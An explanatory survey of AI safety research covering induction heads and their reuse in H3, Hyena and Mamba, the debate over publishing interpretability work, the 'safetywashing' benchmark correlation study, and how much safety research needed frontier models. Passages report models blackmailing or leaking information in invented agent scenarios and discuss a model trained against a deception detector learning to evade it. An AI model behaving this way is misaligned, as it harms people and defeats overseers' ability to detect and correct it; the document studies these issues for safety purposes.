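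They had no such removal experiments for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some of that missing evidence. In models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, removing all the induction heads reduced predictions on artificial sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads made little difference. These models are still much smaller than frontier models, and artificial sequences are close to the task that defines an induction head, so the claim about in-context learning in general remains unproven.

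The sudden appearance of induction heads also interested Olsson and colleagues because dangerous abilities might appear suddenly too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input's length. Nobody has shown that a similar calculation works for a dangerous ability in a full-sized model.

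### Cheaper models for long inputs

Attention requires a lot of computation for long inputs. Each head compares every token with all earlier ones, so the work for an input of N tokens grows with N². In several alternative designs, it grows with N log N. For an input of 65,536 tokens, about the length of a short novel, N² is about 4.3 billion and N log₂ N is about 1 million, or 4,096 times less. The real savings are smaller because these formulas leave out fixed overhead and how efficiently each method uses the chips.

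One family of alternatives, state space models, carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ  
yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ is the summary and yᵢ is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. By 2022, these models did well on audio but lagged behind transformers on language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used research on induction heads to find out why. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special token appears in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The figures below are percentages of correct answers from two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier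 state space designs, and H3 is the new one.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They built H3 to supply both:

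output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are versions of the input, much like queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The shift model holds recent tokens for a few steps, so "a" is still available when "2" arrives. The inner multiplication lets "2" through only if "a" came just before it. The diagonal model then stores "2" for the rest of the sequence, and the outer multiplication releases it when "a" appears again. The explanation of how attention does this was almost a specification for the layer that replaced it. The shift model does what the first attention head does in the A B C A example, and the outer multiplication does the induction head's matching.

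### How well H3 and its successors worked

H3 narrowed the gap on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web pages and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The researchers also tried hybrids that kept two attention layers.

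| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (attention in every layer) | – | 20.6 |

The hybrid beat the transformer. A larger H3 hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when given no worked examples. OPT and GPT-Neo, two openly available transformers of the same size, averaged 55.5% and 54.6%. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. H3 without attention was weaker. At 125 million parameters, it averaged 40.4% on SuperGLUE, while the hybrid averaged 53.9% and the two transformers about 50%.

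*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, February 2023) introduced Hyena, which generalises H3 by alternating two operations that need little compute. One combines each token with earlier ones according to how far back they are, and the other multiplies the result by numbers that depend on the text. On associative recall with 131,000 tokens, Hyena's accuracy was 97.2% and H3's was 0.6%. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters came within 0.1 of a transformer's perplexity using 18% fewer training operations. Hyena ran about twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but it was slower on short inputs.

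A post on the blog of the Ermon Group, one of the laboratories behind Hyena, says the work "would not have been possible without" several earlier lines of research, including designs for long sequences and interpretability studies of how transformers work, such as the one by Olsson and colleagues.

### Whether the finding mattered

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, treated H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author still doubted that such designs would become the state of the art. One commenter said that no advance credited to interpretability had led to real progress in capabilities, especially progress that persisted as models grew. The commenter found this unsurprising, because attempts to build extra structure into neural networks usually lose to simpler methods with more computing power.

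That judgement now looks too strong. Together AI, a company that worked on these designs, later released StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines parts of Hyena and the transformer. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a state space model that builds directly on H3's design. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena. Earlier state space models process every token with the same matrices, whereas Mamba adjusts some of them to the current token, so it can keep important information and discard the rest. Gu and Dao used the induction head task both to motivate this change and to test it. They report that Mamba still solves the task on sequences of more than a million tokens, and that a version with 3 billion parameters matches transformers twice its size.

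The hybrids of 2025 and 2026 aren't all based on the same earlier design, because the term covers any model that mixes attention with layers that need less computation. Hybrids that use Mamba layers are based partly on H3, but those that use some form of linear attention, an approximation of attention that is older than H3, may not be based on it at all. The leading companies keep most details of their best models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use any of these ideas.

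Even where a design clearly drew on work on induction heads, researchers might have developed it without that work. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper on neural memory, six years before Olsson and colleagues' work, and H3's multiplications came from linear attention. Most of the hybrid's success came from putting some attention back, and Fu and colleagues' perplexity results suggest that a hybrid didn't need H3. Without attention, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points, but once both designs had two attention layers, its lead shrank to 0.2.

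Interpretability probably helped designers most by showing them which small experiments to trust. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to think that these particular artificial tasks matter for real language. Poli and colleagues found that designs ranked in the same order on their artificial tasks as on a large collection of real text. A designer can therefore test an idea in a two-layer model and reject it if it is bad, before paying to train a large one. This probably saved time, though nobody has estimated how much.

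The case also shows that capabilities researchers can use weaker evidence than safety researchers need. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for large models preliminary and indirect. That evidence was enough for H3's designers, who only needed a promising idea they could test by training a model. Someone who wants to rule out a danger by inspecting a model's internals can't rely on a hypothesis that may be false in large models.

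### The argument over publication

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that interpretability researchers should keep their work private if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. He proposed a network of people in different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares supports interpretability research and thought it more urgent to stop open publication of direct capabilities research. He guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected it to produce serious capability gains before researchers understood models well enough to make them safe.

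Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two other safety researchers, recommended deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would widely publish work with little potential to advance capabilities, and show riskier work to a few trusted people first. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a few decisions would account for most of the harm or benefit, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results shouldn't assume that a major one will be safe too. They also suspected that better interpretability tools would be more useful for both safety and capabilities.

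Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction heads paper, favours publishing interpretability research openly. He accepts that the paper had some direct effect on capabilities, but thinks the benefits of a large academic field outweigh the harm that secrecy would prevent. He'd also be glad if interpretability drew people away from capabilities research. He thinks work that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing, so the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish.

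These positions have a lot in common, since Soares did not want to close the whole field and Nanda did not dismiss every risk. The two disagree mainly about how much harm secrecy does and how well anyone can predict a dangerous result. A reader of Soares's post argued that the harm depends on what form success takes. A small group might find one great insight in private, but good software, like the tools programmers use to train neural networks, needs thousands of users who complain and suggest improvements. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

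A commenter on the H3 case argued that publication favours capabilities because improving models is easier than aligning them and more people work on it. Another replied that one more way to improve a model adds little if many easy ways already exist, whereas a single workable method could be enormously valuable to people with a hard problem and few ideas. The reasoning is sound, but a published finding helps safety in this way only if it contains such a method. Designers had a usable test based on induction heads within months, but nobody has yet turned them into a comparable safety technique.

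H3 is also a problem for the case-by-case approach. A reviewer in early 2022 would have seen a careful study of how transformers repeat patterns, which proposed no new architecture. The reviewer would have needed unusual foresight to predict that the study's test tasks would help people replace attention. But if Anthropic had kept the finding private, outside researchers such as Muşat and colleagues could not have checked or extended it.

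### Using interpretability during training

By 2026, some researchers wanted to use interpretability to change models directly as they learned. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, sets out a plan to break each training update into parts with understandable labels and choose which parts the model should learn.

One example is a model that trains on arithmetic written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches it both arithmetic and talking like a pirate. Goodfire's tools would identify the parts of the update associated with pirate speech and keep only the arithmetic. Simply deleting those parts fails, because the model learns another way to produce the slang as training continues. Goodfire says it has better methods, but that so far they handle only fairly simple behaviours.

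The company expects the approach to make models easier to align and help them learn more from each example. If it works, it will be both safety and capabilities research, as RLHF was.

The main objection is that training a model against a measuring tool can make the tool unreliable. A model that loses reward whenever a detector finds deception may become honest, or it may become deceptive in a way the detector misses. The second outcome is worse than having no detector, because developers will think they have solved the problem. Critics doubt that selecting parts of an update avoids this, since the unwanted behaviour could survive in parts that nobody understands.

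Goodfire agrees that simple versions have this problem, but says it has found ways to reduce it. In an experiment on made-up facts, it rewarded the model using a detector that read the internals of a copy that training could not alter. Goodfire reports that the model made up fewer facts, and that the detector still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens of training. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own result for one behaviour. A model that makes things up also has less to gain from fooling a detector than one that is hiding its aims.

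As a more general safeguard, Goodfire suggests using interpretability tools that take little compute during training and reserving different, more thorough ones for the final test. It describes this as a hypothetical solution that would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a frontier model. It also acknowledges that its tools may share assumptions about how models store information, which limits the final test's independence. A model that had learned to get past the training tools might then pass the final test for the same reason.

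## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies often cite safety benchmarks when they describe a new model as safer than the last one. But a model may do better on a test of truthfulness simply because it has learned more facts. Ren and colleagues, mostly researchers at the Center for AI Safety, use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. In 2024 they measured how many safety benchmarks make this possible.

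### Reducing capability to one number

The researchers gave 12 capability benchmarks to 26 chat models, which developers had trained to hold conversations and follow instructions. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, medical exam questions, logic and common sense, among other things. The researchers put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominated because of its units. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its rescaled results, z₁ to z₁₂:

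capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always produce bigger differences.) This sum, called the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so models good at one benchmark tended to be good at most of the others. Models' scores on this sum ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

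Ren and colleagues also estimated the number of calculations used to train each model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. Base models, which have had only pre-training, rank in almost the same order by this estimate as by capability score.

### Comparing two rankings

To compare capability with safety, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and close to 0 if the orders have nothing to do with each other. When no models tie, the formula is

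ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The five models below are invented, and so are all their scores. Higher scores are better, and ranks are in brackets.

| Invented model | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Resistance to flattering the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 (1) | 71 (2) | 30 (5) |
| B | 2.5 (2) | 74 (1) | 45 (3) |
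| C | 0.5 (3) | 60 (3) | 40 (4) |
| D | −2.0 (4) | 52 (4) | 62 (1) |
| E | −5.0 (5) | 41 (5) | 55 (2) |

On the quiz, only A and B swap places, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On flattery, Σd² = 16 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 36 and ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. A company could expect to raise its quiz score just by training a bigger model, but that model would probably flatter users more.

A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If the quiz scores ran only from 70.1 to 70.5, the correlation could still be 0.9, but nobody could advertise such a small difference as progress. Ren and colleagues therefore consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when its scores both correlate strongly with capability and rise steeply with it.

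### Which safety scores rise and which fall

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, compared with about 0.82 for the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.4 low. The table gives some of their results for chat models. They scored every benchmark so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

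| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral judgements | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Coping with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.69 |
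| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | GCG | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Not repeating the answer the user prefers | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 | −0.91 |

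GPQA is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals.

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. The results at the bottom of the table matter as much for the complementarity claim as those at the top. An increase in capability that improves a model's answers about morality also gives it more knowledge useful for making weapons, so overall danger can grow while most safety scores improve.

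Sycophancy also got worse with capability in base models, where the correlation was −0.66. Those models hadn't been trained on human approval, so RLHF can't fully explain sycophancy. Perhaps larger models are better at inferring what a prompt's writer believes, and continue the text to match.

Ren and colleagues think verbal arguments are a poor guide to these results. One can argue that resisting attacks is separate from general ability because attackers look for rare failures, and the jailbreak results fit this argument. One can also argue that it is part of general ability because a clever system is harder to fool, and the AdvGLUE results fit that argument. The researchers conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding this kind of research.

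That conclusion is too strong, because one of the researchers wrote the arguments on both sides and the team didn't ask theorists to predict the correlations in advance. Reasoning also worked well for weapons knowledge, where the team called the negative correlation obvious before presenting the figures. A rough theory of training can therefore give researchers reason to suspect that a danger will grow with capability, but they need measurements to find out whether a particular benchmark detects it.

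### How the scoring rule changes the answer

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, shows how much depends on scoring. Suppose a model gives the same confidence c for every answer and is right a share p of the time. Its Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy. A hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model that is right 95% of the time but claims 85% confidence is less well calibrated, but its score is 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, which looks much better.

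Ren and colleagues found this problem in real chat models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rankings by Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96. When they scored calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 0.20. The Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on one model, since accuracy then stays roughly fixed, but it is misleading in comparisons between different models.

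BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and unambiguous ones for comparison. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlated with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues blame such cases partly on public relations. They also think that researchers relabel capability work to attract grants, and that people assume anything from a safety team is safety research.

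### Working on what scale will not solve

In the version of the study published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should prioritise measures that aren't highly correlated with scale. They draw on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that can use ever more computing power eventually overtake methods that make clever use of a fixed amount. If larger models make fewer factual mistakes anyway, safety researchers can leave those to capabilities researchers and work on flattery or jailbreaks. The team also recommends that the designers of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

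Ren and colleagues would also count it as a success if a safety technique made a property start improving with scale, because researchers could then move to another problem. This is sensible, but it makes correlations harder to interpret. Once such a technique is in general use, the benchmark for that property will correlate highly with capability, and an outsider could conclude that capability gains would have solved the problem without the technique.

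Safety training seems to have already weakened the link between capability and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Among base models, resistance to jailbreaks written by people had a correlation of −0.79 with capability, compared with −0.31 among chat models. Base models have had no training in refusal, so a more capable one probably gives more competent help with the harmful request. The correlation depends on how much safety work developers have done on the models.

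Correlations across models also can't show whether a researcher's own method improved safety. To find out, she needs to measure both safety and general capability before and after applying the method, as two of the researchers behind the study had already recommended. For image models, the safety score might be how well the model detects unfamiliar inputs, and the capability score its accuracy at classifying ordinary pictures. These scores rise together in ordinary models, so her method needs to raise the safety score by more than the gain in accuracy would predict.

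Suppose each extra point of accuracy normally comes with two extra points on the safety score. If a method adds 3 points of accuracy and 6 of safety, it has only made the model more capable. If it adds 4 points of safety and none of accuracy, it has made differential progress. If it lowers accuracy, that loss is an alignment tax, which can be seen by comparing both scores.

This turns a vague worry about capabilities externalities into something a laboratory can check in an afternoon. But it covers only the model being studied, so it would have missed the later use of induction head research in designing H3.

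### What a high correlation leaves open

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can't separate safety progress from general progress, but the property it measures can still matter. If a hospital's chatbot invents fewer drug doses, patients are safer, whichever kind of research produced the improvement. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary distinctions. Ren and colleagues could agree about the chatbot but reply that safety researchers are few, and that capabilities researchers will fix its mistakes without them. That reply is about how to divide the work, and it assumes that the improvement will arrive before the mistakes do much harm.

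The correlation also doesn't guarantee that the property will keep improving. The study compared models that existed in 2024, and the researchers have acknowledged elsewhere that correlations can change. Truthfulness seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might change in the same way. The correlation could also weaken. A model that knows the correct answer to every TruthfulQA question could still lie when lying is to its advantage, and no one could tell this from its score.

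MT-Bench has the same limitation. It consists of 80 conversations, and another language model grades the answers by how well they would please people. Ren and colleagues infer from its high correlation with general capability that aligning models with human preferences may not be a distinct area of safety research. They also concede that current benchmarks miss the rare, dangerous cases that alignment researchers worry about. If so, we can infer very little about those cases from MT-Bench's correlation.

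Sometimes a high correlation with capability does show that a safety test is mislabelled. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 capability and safety benchmarks using 53 models, and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

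### What a low correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have no correlation with capability, and it would measure nothing. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), illustrates how choosing benchmarks for their low correlation can lead researchers to pick the worse of two benchmarks.

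The audit covers tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In a benchmark called R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of agents at work and decides whether each is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe gets

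F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The team also scored the same answers in other ways. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. Choosing a safety measure for its low correlation with capability would therefore favour specificity, even though a model can get full marks on it by calling every record safe. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct verdicts on safe records with the share on unsafe ones, so a model that gives every record the same verdict scores just 0.5. This makes it a much better measure, and its correlation with MMLU was 0.71. Recognising danger takes ability,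 so we should expect scores on a good test of it to rise with capability.

A low or negative correlation can also come from incompetence. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so it counts a failed attempt as safe, just like a refusal. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but the worst R-Judge specificity, and it was among the weakest on GPQA.

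### Whether the results hold for newer models

Meta, Google, Alibaba and other developers have since replaced the models that Ren and colleagues tested. In 2024, the team also left most closed commercial models out of the main analysis for technical reasons. The 26 chat models came from only eight developers, and eight of the models belonged to the Qwen-1.5 family. If the 26 models were independent and there were no true relationship, chance alone would produce correlations between about -0.39 and 0.39 in 95% of samples. The range is wider when models are related. So the correlations near 0.8 are much more reliable than any ranking among the low ones.

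Desai and colleagues come closest to a replication, with similar results for models released before and after October 2024. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so some dangers still grew with capability in the newer models.

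Their results also suggest that "safety" is too broad a category to follow a single trend. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous. Tests with the same label often gave conflicting results, which might mean that some are bad tests or that the label covers several things. Whether another language model graded the answers was a better predictor of how closely two benchmarks' results matched than whether the benchmarks were labeled as measuring the same property. Some of the correlations in the 2024 study may therefore reflect the format of a test as well as its subject.

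Wang and colleagues show that such correlations can be unstable when few models are tested. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The researchers also gave models invented scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores on MMLU and GPQA tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger group of 40 models the correlation was −0.16, though the uncertainty is large enough that the relationship may not have changed. Some models ran against this trend. o3-mini, which had the highest GPQA score of the 18 models that completed the main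 agent benchmarks, chose blackmail or leaking in 1% of its decisions, while the much weaker Mistral-Large did so in 85%.

Models of similar capability differed in safety depending on who developed them. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA results, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the developer was associated with a model's safety rank, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). The association was 0.34 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.57 for jailbreaks. The study covered only a few models from each developer, and two knowledge tests are a crude measure of what an agent can do. Still, the results suggest that developers' training choices affect safety separately from capability, which is what differential progress requires.

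## 521 safety contributions: how many needed frontier models

AI companies often defend building more capable models by saying that safety researchers need them. If they are right, a company that cares about safety has to stay near the frontier, and slowing capabilities research would slow safety research too. The defence is much weaker if older models are good enough for most of the work. People argued about this for years with little data. In 2026, a LessWrong contributor scored several hundred pieces of safety research by how much each had depended on a frontier model, and found that very few had needed one.

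### The companies' case

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on frontier models. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles and developers train on its judgements. Researchers also have to learn how safety methods and dangers change as models grow, since the models that worry them most don't exist yet. Finally, if future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that convincing evidence of this could come only from work with large models.

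These reasons justify different amounts of access to frontier models. Researchers need small models as well as large ones to learn how a danger changes with size. A method that needs a large model may not need the largest. Debate needed far larger models than Christiano had expected, but models of any given size soon stop being the most advanced. The worry about dangers near human level is a reason to use the newest models in particular, but Anthropic planned to do part of that work on small ones, by training tendencies such as deception into models too weak to do harm and studying those tendencies in isolation.

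Anthropic also says it has to develop its own models because interpretability, further training and reinforcement learning require the model itself, which customers who send it questions over the internet don't have. Researchers can also do this kind of work on models that anyone can download, though these have usually been weaker than the best closed ones.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a milder version of the claim. He wrote that safety and capabilities "often" have to advance together and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should still rise. His evidence is weak, because a company that assigns its safety staff to its best models will do its best safety work on them, whether or not older models would have been good enough.

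Both documents were still on the companies' websites in mid-2026. That alone is weak evidence of what the companies now believe, but their other statements are consistent with the documents. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* rejects the idea that anyone can predict all future alignment problems from theory, and commits the company to testing systems in the real world. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, went further in *The Checklist*, writing that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and that staying close to the frontier was perhaps its top priority for the time being, subject to strict safety constraints. Both companies also make their money from capable models. Their belief may still be true, but because it suits their business, outsiders should want evidence from other sources.

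### Whether early capabilities research buys time

The companies' claim is about who has access to the newest models. Kaj Sotala's *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022) argues more broadly that alignment researchers need capabilities research to happen, whoever does it. To align AGI, people must understand how it works, which they don't yet, and capabilities research could teach them. That research is also likely to go more slowly now than later, when researchers will have more computing power and know more about the brain. If everyone held back, progress might come in a sudden burst that left no time to apply the new knowledge to safety. On this view, doing capabilities research early gives alignment researchers more time to work effectively.

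Sotala's view came partly from experience. He had given up research on AI strategy because every conclusion rested on guesses about what AGI would be like. He also pointed to InstructGPT, which produced confident nonsense when asked questions it couldn't answer correctly. Researchers could study this as a mild, concrete case of something like deception, and engineers who only wanted a reliable product had a reason to fix it. He didn't expect InstructGPT alone to produce any important insight, but he thought many small insights might add up.

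The first step of his argument applies a version of the understanding claim to repairing a danger. One commenter agreed with that step but denied that most capabilities research provides that understanding, since people improve models without knowing what happens inside them. An engineer who finds that a new engine runs surprisingly well has learned very little until he fits it with thermometers and pressure gauges. Another participant replied that nobody can put gauges in an engine that doesn't exist. The history of interpretability supports this reply, because Olsson and colleagues could not have found induction heads before transformers existed.

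In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues against the claim about time. He accepts that some safety work, which he calls endgame safety, has to wait until people are building AGI, such as checking its actual code for bugs. But he sees no reason to hurry towards it. If capabilities research merely brings AGI forward by some number of years, he argues, the effect is the same as if every alignment researcher had hibernated for those years.

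A commenter objected that this misdescribes Sotala, who had said that early capabilities research would lengthen the useful period. Byrnes edited his essay to treat that argument separately. Made-up numbers from a reader of Sotala's post show where the two men disagree. Would alignment researchers rather have ten years before AGI, with the right kind of system to study only in the last two, or six years with such a system throughout? Suppose a year of work with the right kind of system is worth k years without it. Then:

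ten years, system available for two = 8 + 2k  
six years, system available throughout = 6k

The shorter schedule is better if k is greater than 2. But if early capabilities research only moves the whole schedule forward, the result is six years with the system available for the last two. That is worth 4 + 2k, which is less than 8 + 2k for any k.

Byrnes expects something close to the second outcome. He thinks today's chips could already run AGI if anyone knew the right algorithms, so he doubts that starting early would make progress more gradual. He also thinks the last years before AGI will be a bad time to do research, partly because developers will fear that someone less careful will deploy first. New concepts take years to work out and teach, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't produce them ten times as fast. A researcher who can reproduce a failure may still not know how to fix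 it, or may apply a patch that only hides it.

His case depends on researchers having useful work to do in the meantime. One reader who agreed with him thought that alignment research would eventually have stalled if capabilities had stayed at their 2007 level for 50 years, but that the field was very far from that point. The LessWrong study can be used to check whether researchers did find useful work on the models they had.

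### Scoring the research

The study covered 521 papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, from three annual reviews of technical safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored each item from 1 to 4 after receiving the item, its date, a list of the models used in it and information about the strongest language model of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol found too little evidence to score 44 items, which left 477.

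| Score | Meaning | Example | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The work needed no AI model | Definitions and proofs about reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in what it is rewarded for | 12.4% |
| 2 | Older, smaller or weaker models were enough | A way of training models to withstand unforeseen attacks, shown on Llama-2-7B-chat and two older models | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but the central result also held in weaker ones | Tests in which AI agents blackmailed people in invented scenarios | 32.9% |
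| 4 | The central result needed a frontier model | Training o1, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, to think through written safety rules before answering | 2.7% |

Of the items, 64.4% needed no frontier model. To score a 4, an item had to use a frontier model and contain evidence that a weaker model would not have been enough. Only 13 items met both requirements.

The pattern changes for highly cited papers, which the author defined as those in the top quarter for citations per year since publication (at least 45.8 a year).

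| Group | No frontier model needed | Assisted by stronger models | Dependent on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored items | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Highly cited items | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Items with an author at a frontier company | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Items from other known employers | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Seven of the 13 scored items that needed a frontier model were highly cited, compared with 89 of the other 464. Those seven made up 7.3% of the 96 scored items in the highly cited group. Work that needs a frontier model is rare, but other researchers seem to pay it unusual attention. Some of that attention may be due to the fame of the companies that do it. Frontier companies helped produce 36.3% of the items with known employers and 52.0% of the highly cited ones.

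Scores varied more between fields of safety research than between employers. All 43 items on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. The most common score for evaluations and benchmarks was 3, which 62.5% of those items received. The highest share of frontier-dependent items, 8.9%, was in control and monitoring, where researchers design ways to supervise a model that might be working against them. That makes sense because researchers can't properly test such a scheme on a model too weak to get round it.

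The interpretability figure partly weakens Anthropic's earlier claim that interpretability work requires developing large models in-house. A study such as the one on induction heads can be complete without a frontier model, but a developer who wants to know what is happening inside a frontier model still has to study that model.

### How far to trust the scores

The author scored ten randomly chosen items by hand and gave the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol on five. The other five each got a 2 from one and a 3 from the other, with the model scoring higher on four. The author kept an item at 2 whenever its central claim already held in a non-frontier model, but the written definition of a 3 also says that the central result holds below the frontier, so the two scores overlap. The share of research that stronger models assisted could easily be well above or below a third.

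The hand check provides no evidence about the frontier-dependent items, because none of the disagreements involved a 4. It was too small to test those items reliably. If 2.7% of items deserve a 4, a random sample of ten will contain none about three-quarters of the time.

In a larger and more reassuring test, the author scored the same 100 items using three versions of the instructions: the normal one, one looser about what counts as dependence on frontier models, and one stricter. No items scored 4 under the normal and stricter versions, and 5% did under the looser one. That share is still small, but 5% of the full set would be about 24 items instead of 13.

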